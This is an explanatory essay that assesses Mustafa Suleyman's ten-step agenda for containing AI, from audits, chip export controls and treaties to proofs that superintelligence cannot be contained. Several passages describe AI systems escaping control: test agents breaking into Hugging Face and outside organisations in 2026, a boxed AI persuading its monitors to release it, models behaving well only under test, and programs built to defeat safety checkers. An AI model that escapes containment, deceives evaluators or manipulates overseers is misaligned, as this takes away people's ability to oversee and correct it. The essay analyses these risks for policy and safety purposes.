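Mitcham and Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, think Apollo is the wrong model for an international AI safety programme. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the Moon and raising people out of poverty. The Moon landing was a daunting engineering problem, but everyone could agree on whether it had succeeded. They call an AI safety programme a "wicked problem", meaning one that people cannot even agree on how to define. Some safety research does resemble Apollo, since engineers can agree on whether an isolated machine stayed isolated. But engineers don't agree on what would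 prove a very capable model safe, and a bigger budget would not settle that.

In 2023 Suleyman expected part of the work to get easier. He told 80,000 Hours that developers could align models better with each tenfold increase in training compute, because larger models behaved more precisely as intended. He gave the example of early models producing racist and toxic text that later ones could avoid. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable than those chatbots, so good behavior in conversation turned out to be weak evidence of how a model acts when it has tools.

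### Audits

The second step is independent audits, which let outsiders check a company's safeguards. Suleyman and Bhaskar want auditors to attack models under controlled conditions, a practice known as red teaming. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman said that two checks should become compulsory: a scale audit, in which a company discloses the size of its latest model, and a test for harmful abilities, such as coaching someone to build a biological weapon.

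He also thought auditors would be hard to find, because a doctoral student who learns a laboratory's secrets may go to work for its competitor two years later. Suleyman preferred the consulting firms that companies already hire to try to break into their computer systems, because these firms have a commercial reason to keep secrets and can say publicly whether a client meets a standard. But a firm that hopes for another contract also has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

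American states have started to write audits into law. Illinois requires safety audits under SB 315. In October 2026 California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. An audit limits AI only if somebody has to act on a bad result, so the most important part of such laws is what they require after a model fails.

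### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord asks each developer for four layers of control:

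- internal controls that monitor a model for dangerous abilities and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from both.

Microsoft did not sign the accord. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text. Amazon did not sign either, though its founder, Jeff Bezos, was also there. Mark Zuckerberg had come up with the idea and circulated a draft beforehand, so Meta, one of the companies the accord is meant to restrain, wrote much of it.

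Suleyman has made containment Microsoft AI's public doctrine, but Microsoft still hasn't signed a set of commitments that its main competitors have accepted. This doesn't prove that the company opposes outside testing. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluation before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

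Those commitments are modest. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, notes that the accord is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, and argues that every signatory was already doing what it committed to do. The same companies had spent September calling for binding federal oversight. When they signed, the accord had no deadlines or penalties.

The accord has since gained some deadlines. US officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The same six companies attended, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns. The accord still doesn't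 let an auditor or the government stop a company from releasing a model that fails.

### Choke points

The third step is to use choke points to gain time. The strongest real-world example is the American controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, before the book was published. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that they were "a declaration of economic war". He guessed that they slowed China by only 30 to 50 per cent, because Chinese companies could still buy a weaker chip, the H800, and compensate by buying more. He expected the next generation of chips, which China would not be able to buy at all, to be a much bigger obstacle.

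The policy then loosened. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, independent US testers had to check the chips, and a 25 per cent tariff applied. By 11 May the Commerce Department had licensed 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies linked to China, according to a congressional report covered in Báo Quảng Ninh's Vietnamese article *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). That was about a quarter of the number requested.

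Many of these chips never reached mainland China, because Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese ones. In November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. China's reluctance shows a limit of choke points, because a country that expects to lose access to a product has a strong incentive to make its own.

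The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell China its more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips. But The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting the models were trained on Blackwell chips. If the finding is right, developers got around the controls where Suleyman expected them to be strongest.

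A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing them. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains. Exporters will need a licence to supply a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Russia or any of about twenty other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so the limit in H100s is

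12,000,000 / (1,980 × 8) ≈ 760 chips.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported divisions within the administration over how to regulate these sales. A choke point that depends on one government's changing policy may not buy much time, because companies and foreign states can wait for the next change.

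The November rule may not reduce the total number of chips in use. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the company would lose no revenue because so many other customers were waiting. If Kress is right, other buyers will use the same chips, so China would fall behind but AI development as a whole would hardly slow down.

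### Critics who build, and companies with a purpose

The fourth step is for critics to help build AI, on the principle that "credible critics must become practitioners". Suleyman argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that people who don't work with the latest systems will always be a couple of years behind on safety. While Suleyman was at DeepMind, the philosopher Toby Ord visited almost every week for years. Suleyman admired him but doubted the visits had much effect, because Ord was not an engineer and one visitor is not a practical system of oversight.

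The step assumes that critics can stay independent of the company that pays them and that managers will listen to them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September supports arguments both for and against critics working inside AI companies. He understood the subject because he had worked in two frontier laboratories, but he evidently decided that he could do more from outside. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies would give critics similar access without making them employees.

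The fifth step is to create companies that combine profit with a public purpose, which Suleyman tried several times himself. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. They later tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with a legal duty to consider everyone affected by its decisions. In 2019, after two years of work, Google also set up a nine-member external ethics council. Its members could not block products, and they depended on what the company chose to show them. Campaigners objected to one member's past remarks about gay and transgender people, several other members resigned, and the council collapsed within about a week. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost interest in the proposed structure for DeepMind.

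Suleyman blames the collapse mainly on people's refusal to sit down with those they disagree with. That may be true, but the council was also easy to abandon because Google could carry on as before without it.

The main counterpart is the public benefit corporation, the legal form that Inflection used and that Anthropic and OpenAI have also adopted. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can sue the directors of such a company for neglecting its public purpose. This protects directors who want to put safety first but doesn't let the public force them to do so.

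### Governments

As the sixth step, Suleyman and Bhaskar want governments to "get way more involved" by building technology themselves, hiring people who understand it, setting standards and recording the harms it causes. They also propose licences for the most powerful systems, and higher taxes on capital and automation to pay for security and retraining. An automation tax might slow the adoption of AI a little, but its main purpose is to keep the state solvent if people lose their jobs.

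The European Union has come closest to this. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which cover most frontier systems. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model and order changes. It can take a model off the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

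The 10^25 threshold helps to show how strict the American chip rule is. At 16-bit precision an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If training used 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would need

10^25 / (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or just over a year, to reach the threshold. A Chinese company that stayed below the American limit could therefore train only a model near the bottom of the European category, and slowly.

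The Commission can reject a product, a power the White House accord does not include. But it regulates what companies sell or offer in Europe. The July break-in involved experimental models, and a product law may do little to control unreleased systems. Older models also have until August 2027 to comply.

The American federal government mostly relies on cooperation. According to Crowell & Moring's analysis, in June Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials can examine frontier models before release. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which will make it hard for the force to recommend that America slow down.

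### International agreements

The seventh step is a set of treaties and alliances, including something like a nuclear treaty for AI. Suleyman and Bhaskar are encouraged by the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. That ban was easier to accept than limits on AI would be, because armies had other weapons and economies didn't depend on blinding lasers. Suleyman also wrote an essay about international rules in 2023 with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. Introducing it in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late*, Bremmer claimed that containing AI's destructive potential while keeping its benefits may be the greatest governance challenge humanity has faced.

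In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit, the U.S. government announced that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for AI incidents. In its statement, the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it wouldn't limit what either country can build. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a small agreement like this can come before a larger one, but a larger one may not follow.

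The chip controls work against the engagement with China that the NonZero Newsletter recommends. The remote-access rule came out three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Suleyman had predicted in 2023 that the controls would not "go unpunished". A government following the agenda would have to deny a rival the chips it wants while winning that rival's trust. This is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties while restricting trade with each other. But it would help to offer China something, such as more chips in exchange for inspections.

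### Open failures and public pressure

The eighth step is a culture in which developers admit their failures and share what they learn. Suleyman and Bhaskar take aviation as their example, where investigators publish the causes of crashes so that every airline can learn from them. Suleyman suggested to 80,000 Hours that people who find a weakness in a model should tell the company privately about 60 days before the weakness becomes public.

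OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the Hugging Face break-in, and several state laws now require companies to report critical incidents. But openness can expose companies to penalties. According to AI Central, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed and contained a series of incidents, and plans to compel testimony from METR, a non-profit that audited some of them. Regulators need this information, but companies that expect punishment after every admission will write down less. American aviation addresses this problem with a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that gives pilots limited protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes.

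Competition law is another obstacle. The White House accord has companies meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

The ninth step is a popular movement, because politicians and companies rarely accept burdensome limits unless voters and customers demand them. In his 2024 essay, Suleyman compares this to how growing demand for green energy pushed companies and governments to act. The book also suggests citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of people chosen by lot would discuss how to manage the technology. There is no single mass movement for containing AI, though Crowell & Moring say rising public concern helped prompt the new state laws. Public pressure doesn't always strengthen oversight, and it helped to end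 the little that Google's ethics council provided.

### Coherence, and why layers can fail together

The tenth step is to make the other nine reinforce each other. In a passage of the book quoted by Axios, Suleyman called the result "an overarching lock". He and Bhaskar don't expect any single measure to be enough on its own, so they hope the measures will cover each other's gaps.

A simple calculation shows the attraction of this idea and its weakness. Suppose that each of n layers could prevent a catastrophe on its own, and that each fails with probability f. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is f^n. Nine layers that each failed half the time would all fail together only about once in 500 cases. But suppose there is also a chance c that one event, such as an arms race, defeats every layer at once. The chance of complete failure is then

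c + (1 − c) × f^n.

If c is 20 per cent, the total risk is 20.2 per cent, about a hundred times as high as before. A tenth layer would reduce it only to 20.1 per cent, because extra layers can't bring the risk below c.

The agenda is also less robust than nine independent barriers would be, because most of the steps can't stop a catastrophe alone. An audit needs a regulator to act on it, and public pressure works only through laws or purchases. Only technical barriers, control of chips and a government's power to block a model can stop one directly. The other steps mostly make those three more likely to exist and to work.

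Competition between states threatens several of the steps. A government that fears losing to China is less likely to slow its companies, block a powerful model or sign a treaty. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation, and that these goals partly conflict. He doubts that piecemeal measures can reconcile them.

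However, competition doesn't weaken every step. It is a main reason the United States controls chip exports, although those controls fall mostly on China. European law doesn't depend on whether the United States is willing to slow down, and companies can study safety or share a software fix during a race. So c is probably well below one, even if the treaties fail.

Bad tests could be just as damaging. Company auditors, board committees, European officials and treaty inspectors would all rely on tests of what a model can do. If a model behaved well during tests and differently afterwards, all of them would approve it. Chip limits would still work, because they don't depend on knowing how a model will behave. An agenda with a few very different layers would therefore be safer than one with many layers that rely on the same tests.

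### Who "we" are, and whether the steps are realistic

Suleyman and Bhaskar often write that "we" must do something, and Mitcham and Fuchs complain that the word keeps changing its meaning. Sometimes it refers to the two writers, and at other times to AI researchers, engineers in general, the West or all of humanity. In a passage reproduced by the P2P Foundation, the book says that limiting proliferation means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", and that people may see this as American hegemony. The ambiguity matters here because people in other countries would want to know who was doing the censoring and who had authorised it.

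The book partly anticipates this objection. It admits that "there is no functional 'we'" and replies, "let's build one." The best defence is that a treaty doesn't need every country at the start. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every other country joined later. Many of the ten steps also have an obvious actor, such as a laboratory, an auditor or a legislature. The objection is strongest against the alliances, because a small founding group would have to include the United States and China, the two countries least willing to let each other set the terms.

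Captain Brad Worley, reviewing the book for Air University, the US Air Force's education institution, calls most or all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost. He says Suleyman admits they are unrealistic. But he accepts them as a starting point for discussion, which is roughly how the book presents them.

Recommending something that will probably fail is not contradictory if the alternative is worse, just as a patient may sensibly choose an operation with a one in five chance of success. Events since the book came out have also weakened Worley's argument about bureaucracy and cost. Within three years, states had passed audit laws, the European Union had gained the power to withdraw a model, and the United States had imposed chip rules that one bank thought could cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars. His pessimism looks more justified for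 the steps that require a country to hold back its own companies. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had capped the size of the models their companies could train.

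## Whether a superintelligent system can be contained

The ten-step agenda assumes that engineers can build limits that hold. This assumption is hardest to believe for a superintelligence that far exceeds people in every domain. Some researchers think containing such a system is impossible, and one group has offered a mathematical proof of this.

### The proof from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its proof on a 1936 result by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. Waiting doesn't solve it, because a program that hasn't finished after a year might finish tomorrow.

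No method can always tell whether a program will finish. Suppose a checker could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping for ever if the prediction is that it will finish and stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect one can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes in data D about the state of the world and acts according to its output. Their harming problem is to compute a function Harm(R, D), which returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if it would harm people and lets it run if it would not. They define containment as doing both correctly.

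They then show that nobody can write a version of Harm that works for every program:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to do something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes, and only then.
4. Run the harm-checker on HaltHarm. TRUE means that T finishes, and FALSE means that T runs for ever.
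5. The harm-checker has now solved the halting problem for T. Since T could be any program, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all of them, a perfect harm-checker can't exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a preprint that extends this proof, gives a concrete example. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but they have no proof. A short program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open a safe if it ever found an exception. Certifying that the program will never open the safe would require proving the conjecture.

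To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine could run any program, on data as complex as the state of the world. If so, a guarantee about the machine would have to cover every program it might run, and no procedure can provide such a guarantee.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that no single procedure can give the right answer about every possible program, but people can still get the right answer about a particular one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Mathematicians likewise have no method that settles every mathematical statement, but they can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have even proved that an operating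 system does what its designers specified.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this objection. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and in 2021 nobody knew whether the best known five-state machine, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was one. About forty other machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

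Alfonseca and colleagues reply that proofs of this kind work only for restricted programs, and that a superintelligence meant to deal with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER disagrees, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary, and developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That is a fair answer about what intelligence requires, but in practice developers now build coding agents that write and run new programs, and people pay for these agents in large part because they can do this.

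Someone therefore has to decide which of an agent's programs may run. An imperfect checker can do this if it is allowed to refuse some safe programs. A checker that rejected every program would prevent harm but be useless. Pérez-Acle points to a less extreme example, the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the core of an operating system. It admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

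Any checker that never approves a harmful program will also fail to approve some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to write one that is only slightly longer than the checker. The program searches for the checker's approval of its own code and opens the safe if it finds that approval. Approving the program would make it harmful, so the checker can't approve it, and the program never opens the safe. This limitation makes the checker somewhat less useful to the operator without reducing safety.

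If a program may run for only an hour, an operator can run it in isolation for that hour and see whether it does anything forbidden. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running them, so any method that is faster on every program will sometimes be wrong or fail to give an answer.

How often this matters depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million simple programs at random, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, while tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. He then wrote programs to defeat particular checkers. At all eight time limits he tried, every checker that used less than the full time allowed was wrong about the program written against it. These toy programs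 can't show what the error rate would be for real AI systems, but the contrast still matters because a superintelligence that wanted to get out would choose its programs to defeat the checker.

The claim has also become narrower since its first version. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle. By 2021 they were calling only "total containment" impossible, and they added that an approximate checker could have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of them, still announced the result under a much broader headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

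The proof also applies only to predicting what a program will do, which is the task of the function Harm. Cutting off network access restricts a program whatever it does, so the proof doesn't show that enforceable limits of the kind Suleyman wants must fail. But if the operator wants to use anything the system produces, such as code or a design for a machine, someone has to judge whether it is safe to release, which raises the same problem of prediction.

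### Systems that change themselves

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends avoiding the halting problem by building AI systems that are guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps. It would then be possible in principle to determine whether such a system behaves safely, although doing so could take far too long.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that this works only for one fixed system at one moment. If the system can rewrite itself, its next version may behave differently. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. He also does not think a second AI could do the checking, because an AI capable of auditing a general system would itself be general and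 would need its own auditor.

This is the same kind of result as the halting proof and has the same limits. A developer can avoid needing a method that judges every conceivable change by allowing only changes that come with a proof of safety, or by treating each new version as a new system and testing it in isolation before use. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices, because they restrict how freely the system can develop. They also work only while people control when the changes happen, and Suleyman worries that people might not have that control over a superintelligence that continuously improves itself.

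### Chalmers on leakproof systems

The philosopher David Chalmers considers a form of containment that doesn't require predicting what the AI will do. Developers would create the AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak, watch its behavior, and then decide whether to let it out. He concludes that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because even watching the system lets some information out, and a system that affects nobody is useless.

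The people monitoring a contained system can also release it. A system that could talk to them might offer to cure diseases or end poverty in return for access to the real world. Even without talking to them, a system that had read enough human writing could work out how to behave so that they would let it out. Chalmers infers that developers would have to keep information from getting in as well as out, and avoid leaving hints that the simulated world had a designer. Companies now do almost the opposite, training their models on vast amounts of human writing and then connecting agents to the internet.

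The weak point in the argument is the step from an AI having some effect on people to its having enough effect to escape. Operators can make the AI's channel to people very narrow. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. Each answer doubles the number of options the operator can tell apart, so 27 answers can distinguish about 134 million (2^27), enough to pick one molecule out of 100 million. Chemists could then make the molecule and test it like any other.

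Such a molecule would be a valuable result that leaves little room for persuasion. It could still be a trap if it did harm that the tests missed, and most customers want far more from AI. Operators can therefore trade usefulness for safety by degrees, without having to choose between a useless system and an escaped one.

Chalmers thinks that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a simulated world would almost certainly succeed. But he favours isolating the less capable systems that come first. Developers could study those systems, slow the simulation if they saw something worrying, and decide whether to continue.

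### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that no method can fully control advanced AI. He accepts that people can control simple programs, such as noughts and crosses, but thinks limits on what an advanced system can do would be temporary at best. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, because he expects technology to reach that point eventually and thinks people will get only one chance to deal with it. In that case, he thinks people can hope for "Safer AI" at best, which he considers inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake.

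Part of Yampolskiy's argument concerns the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend money on it, and he knows of no proof that this one is. The lack of a proof is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the problem unsolvable. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says "impossible" can mean either mathematically proven impossible from stated assumptions or "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first sense. But the existing proofs show that no single method works for every system, and they don't rule out building a particular system that people can control.

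*Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper that breaks down the reasoning of people who disagree about AI risk, lists the premises he gave in an interview. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. To guarantee safety, he argues, people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has ever done with complex software. He also argues that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee would cover them, and that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

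The comparison with perpetual motion is weak because such a machine would violate the laws of physics, while no known law forbids a controllable AI. Safety also doesn't require perfect software. Airliners fly with minor faults every day because engineers design them so that no single fault causes a crash. The premise about second chances is harder to answer. Aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes, but people couldn't learn from a failure that caused human extinction.

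### Limits that only have to last long enough

Temporary limits can still be enough. If a company tests a system in isolation for six months and then deletes it, and nobody has copied the weights, the limits only have to hold for those six months. They also only have to withstand what that system can do, which is why Suleyman expects domain-specific systems to be easier to contain.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives another reason to think that limits can gain time. A superintelligence would need knowledge to do great harm, and it would have to get much of it from experiments. Intelligence helps a system choose the right experiment but doesn't speed up the processes being studied, such as cell growth.

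Luuk turns this into a simple model. Let b be the share of the time that a system picks the best available idea to test. The rest of the time it picks at random, and a fraction r of the available ideas would work. The chance that its next experiment succeeds is then

b + (1 − b) × r.

A very intelligent system might have b = 0.9, and an ordinary one b = 0.1. If one idea in ten would work, their chances of success are 0.91 and 0.19, so the first system progresses about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as ideas that work become rarer, but it never progresses more than nine times as fast (0.9 / 0.1).

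In Luuk's simulations, slow experiments also held back a system that always chose the best idea. It needed about 9 units of time when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Compulsory approvals further reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the digital case, the system with b = 0.9 was 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one when neither needed approval, but only 2.8 times as fast when both did, because they waited equally long for permission.

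The ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. A real superintelligence might also invent faster experiments, run thousands at once, or replace some of them with calculation. Luuk acknowledges that experiments cause much less delay in purely digital domains, and that a system already equipped with the necessary knowledge and access doesn't have to experiment at all. His argument is therefore more reassuring about an AI trying to invent a new weapon than about one trying to break out of a computer. If a breakout could happen within days, the barriers would have to be in place before anyone switched the system on.

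### Every developer, for ever

Suleyman asks for much more than one contained system. In his November 2025 essay, every laboratory, start-up and government has to keep its AI contained permanently, and that is before dealing with "the bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers". Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. If n developers each have an independent chance p of a containment failure every year, the chance that none of them fails in t years is

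(1 − p)^(n × t).

| Developers | Years | Yearly chance of failure for each | Chance of no failure at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01% | 90% |

If ten developers each had a failure rate of 1 per cent a year, at least one would probably fail within a decade, even though that rate would be respectable in many industries. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of a decade without a failure to about 90 per cent. That gain disappears if the number of developers grows tenfold, as the argument about proliferation implies it will.

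As with the narrow path, any constant annual risk of failure makes an eventual failure all but certain, but a falling risk might not. If each of the ten developers started at 1 per cent and halved its risk every year, the chance that none of them ever failed would be about 82 per cent. Permanent containment is therefore mathematically possible, but it requires safety to improve quickly and indefinitely while the systems become more capable.

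The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, a catastrophe requires both an unsafe system and failed containment. If only one failure in ten led to disaster, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster, and ten developers would have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for a decade. Developers could also learn from the failures that did not lead to disaster.

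Independence is the least realistic assumption, since developers use many of the same chips, cloud services and software. If all ten developers had identical protections and always failed together, the chance of a decade without failure would rise to 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, because there would be one risk each year instead of ten. But any failure would affect all ten, and no developer would have a working system to help the others.

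Other connections between developers make failure more likely. An escaped system might help others to escape, and a race could lead every company to shorten its tests in the same year. But a small failure at one company may prompt the rest to fix the same flaw.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nine developers each had a yearly failure rate of 0.1 per cent and a tenth had a rate of 10 per cent, the chance of a decade without any failure would be only about 32 per cent, and almost all of the risk would come from the tenth. This is a good reason for Suleyman's insistence on including everyone. It also means that a company can contain its own systems extremely well and barely change the total risk.

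### The break-ins of 2026

No one knows how often containment fails, but some evidence emerged in July 2026. Roughly 700 of OpenAI's test agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests.

If there are about ten frontier developers, failures at two of them in one year suggest an annual rate nearer 20 per cent than 1 per cent. The true rate could be higher, since other companies may have missed failures or kept them quiet. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so this is a rate of escapes rather than disasters. Two companies in one year are also too few for a reliable estimate.

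The incidents are strong evidence that the isolation leading developers used in 2026 was inadequate for the agents they were testing. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could contain a superintelligence, because the agents were not superintelligent and their developers were deliberately testing their hacking skills. In Anthropic's case, the tests were also misconfigured. Engineers can correct such mistakes, and the failure of a badly configured barrier doesn't show that a well-built one would fail. But a barrier that can't hold today's agents won't hold a superintelligence either, so developers have a good deal of ordinary security work to do before the mathematical limits on containment become their main problem.

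## Humanist superintelligence

In his essay of November 2025, Suleyman proposes to avoid these difficulties by not building the kind of system that causes them. His argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligence that keeps improving itself would need containment and alignment for as long as it existed.
2. Nobody has a reassuring account of how to provide them.
3. People can get almost all the benefits of AI from systems with narrower purposes and less freedom to act.
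4. Such systems are easier to contain and align.
5. Developers should therefore build these systems instead.

He calls the alternative humanist superintelligence. Besides keeping mostly to particular domains, it would have limited autonomy and stay subordinate to people.

The case for Microsoft's project depends on the third and fourth steps, because the first two are only reasons not to build an unlimited system. Suleyman supports the third with examples of what AI could do for education, medicine and energy, but he states the fourth in one sentence and offers no evidence for it.

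His promises also vary in strength. In one passage he says humanist superintelligence brings the benefits of science without the "uncontrollable risks", and serves human interests whatever the state of safety research. Near the end he hopes only that it "can avoid some of the risks". The weaker claim is easier to defend, because the stronger one requires something other than progress in safety research to keep the system safe.

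Suleyman also acknowledges that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and says that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this.

### From a warning to a product

*The Coming Wave* treats containment mostly as a burden that societies have to place on companies, while the essay treats it as a feature of one company's products. Albergotti thinks that putting control ahead of capability may not be much of a commercial sacrifice. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, and unpredictable AI still needs human supervision wherever mistakes are serious. He suggests that these customers would be happy with average intelligence if it came with superhuman reliability. Fortune (2025) described the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta.

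A year later, Suleyman also defended specialisation as a way to keep costs low. Microsoft announced a group of specialised models at its annual Ignite conference in November 2026, and he said in an interview there that developing technology for separate domains did this while matching competitors, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026). At the same conference, Satya Nadella warned that a single model with no limits could become a health company or a bank, or even take over the government. He wanted as many models as there are companies. Infobae's *Satya Nadella advirtió que un solo modelo de IA podría dominar* (2026) observed that his position matched what Microsoft was selling at the event.

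A safety policy that also makes money is more likely to last than one that depends on goodwill. But as long as safety and profit both favor the same products, outsiders can't tell which motive Microsoft is following. They would find out if a more general or more autonomous product became the profitable one.

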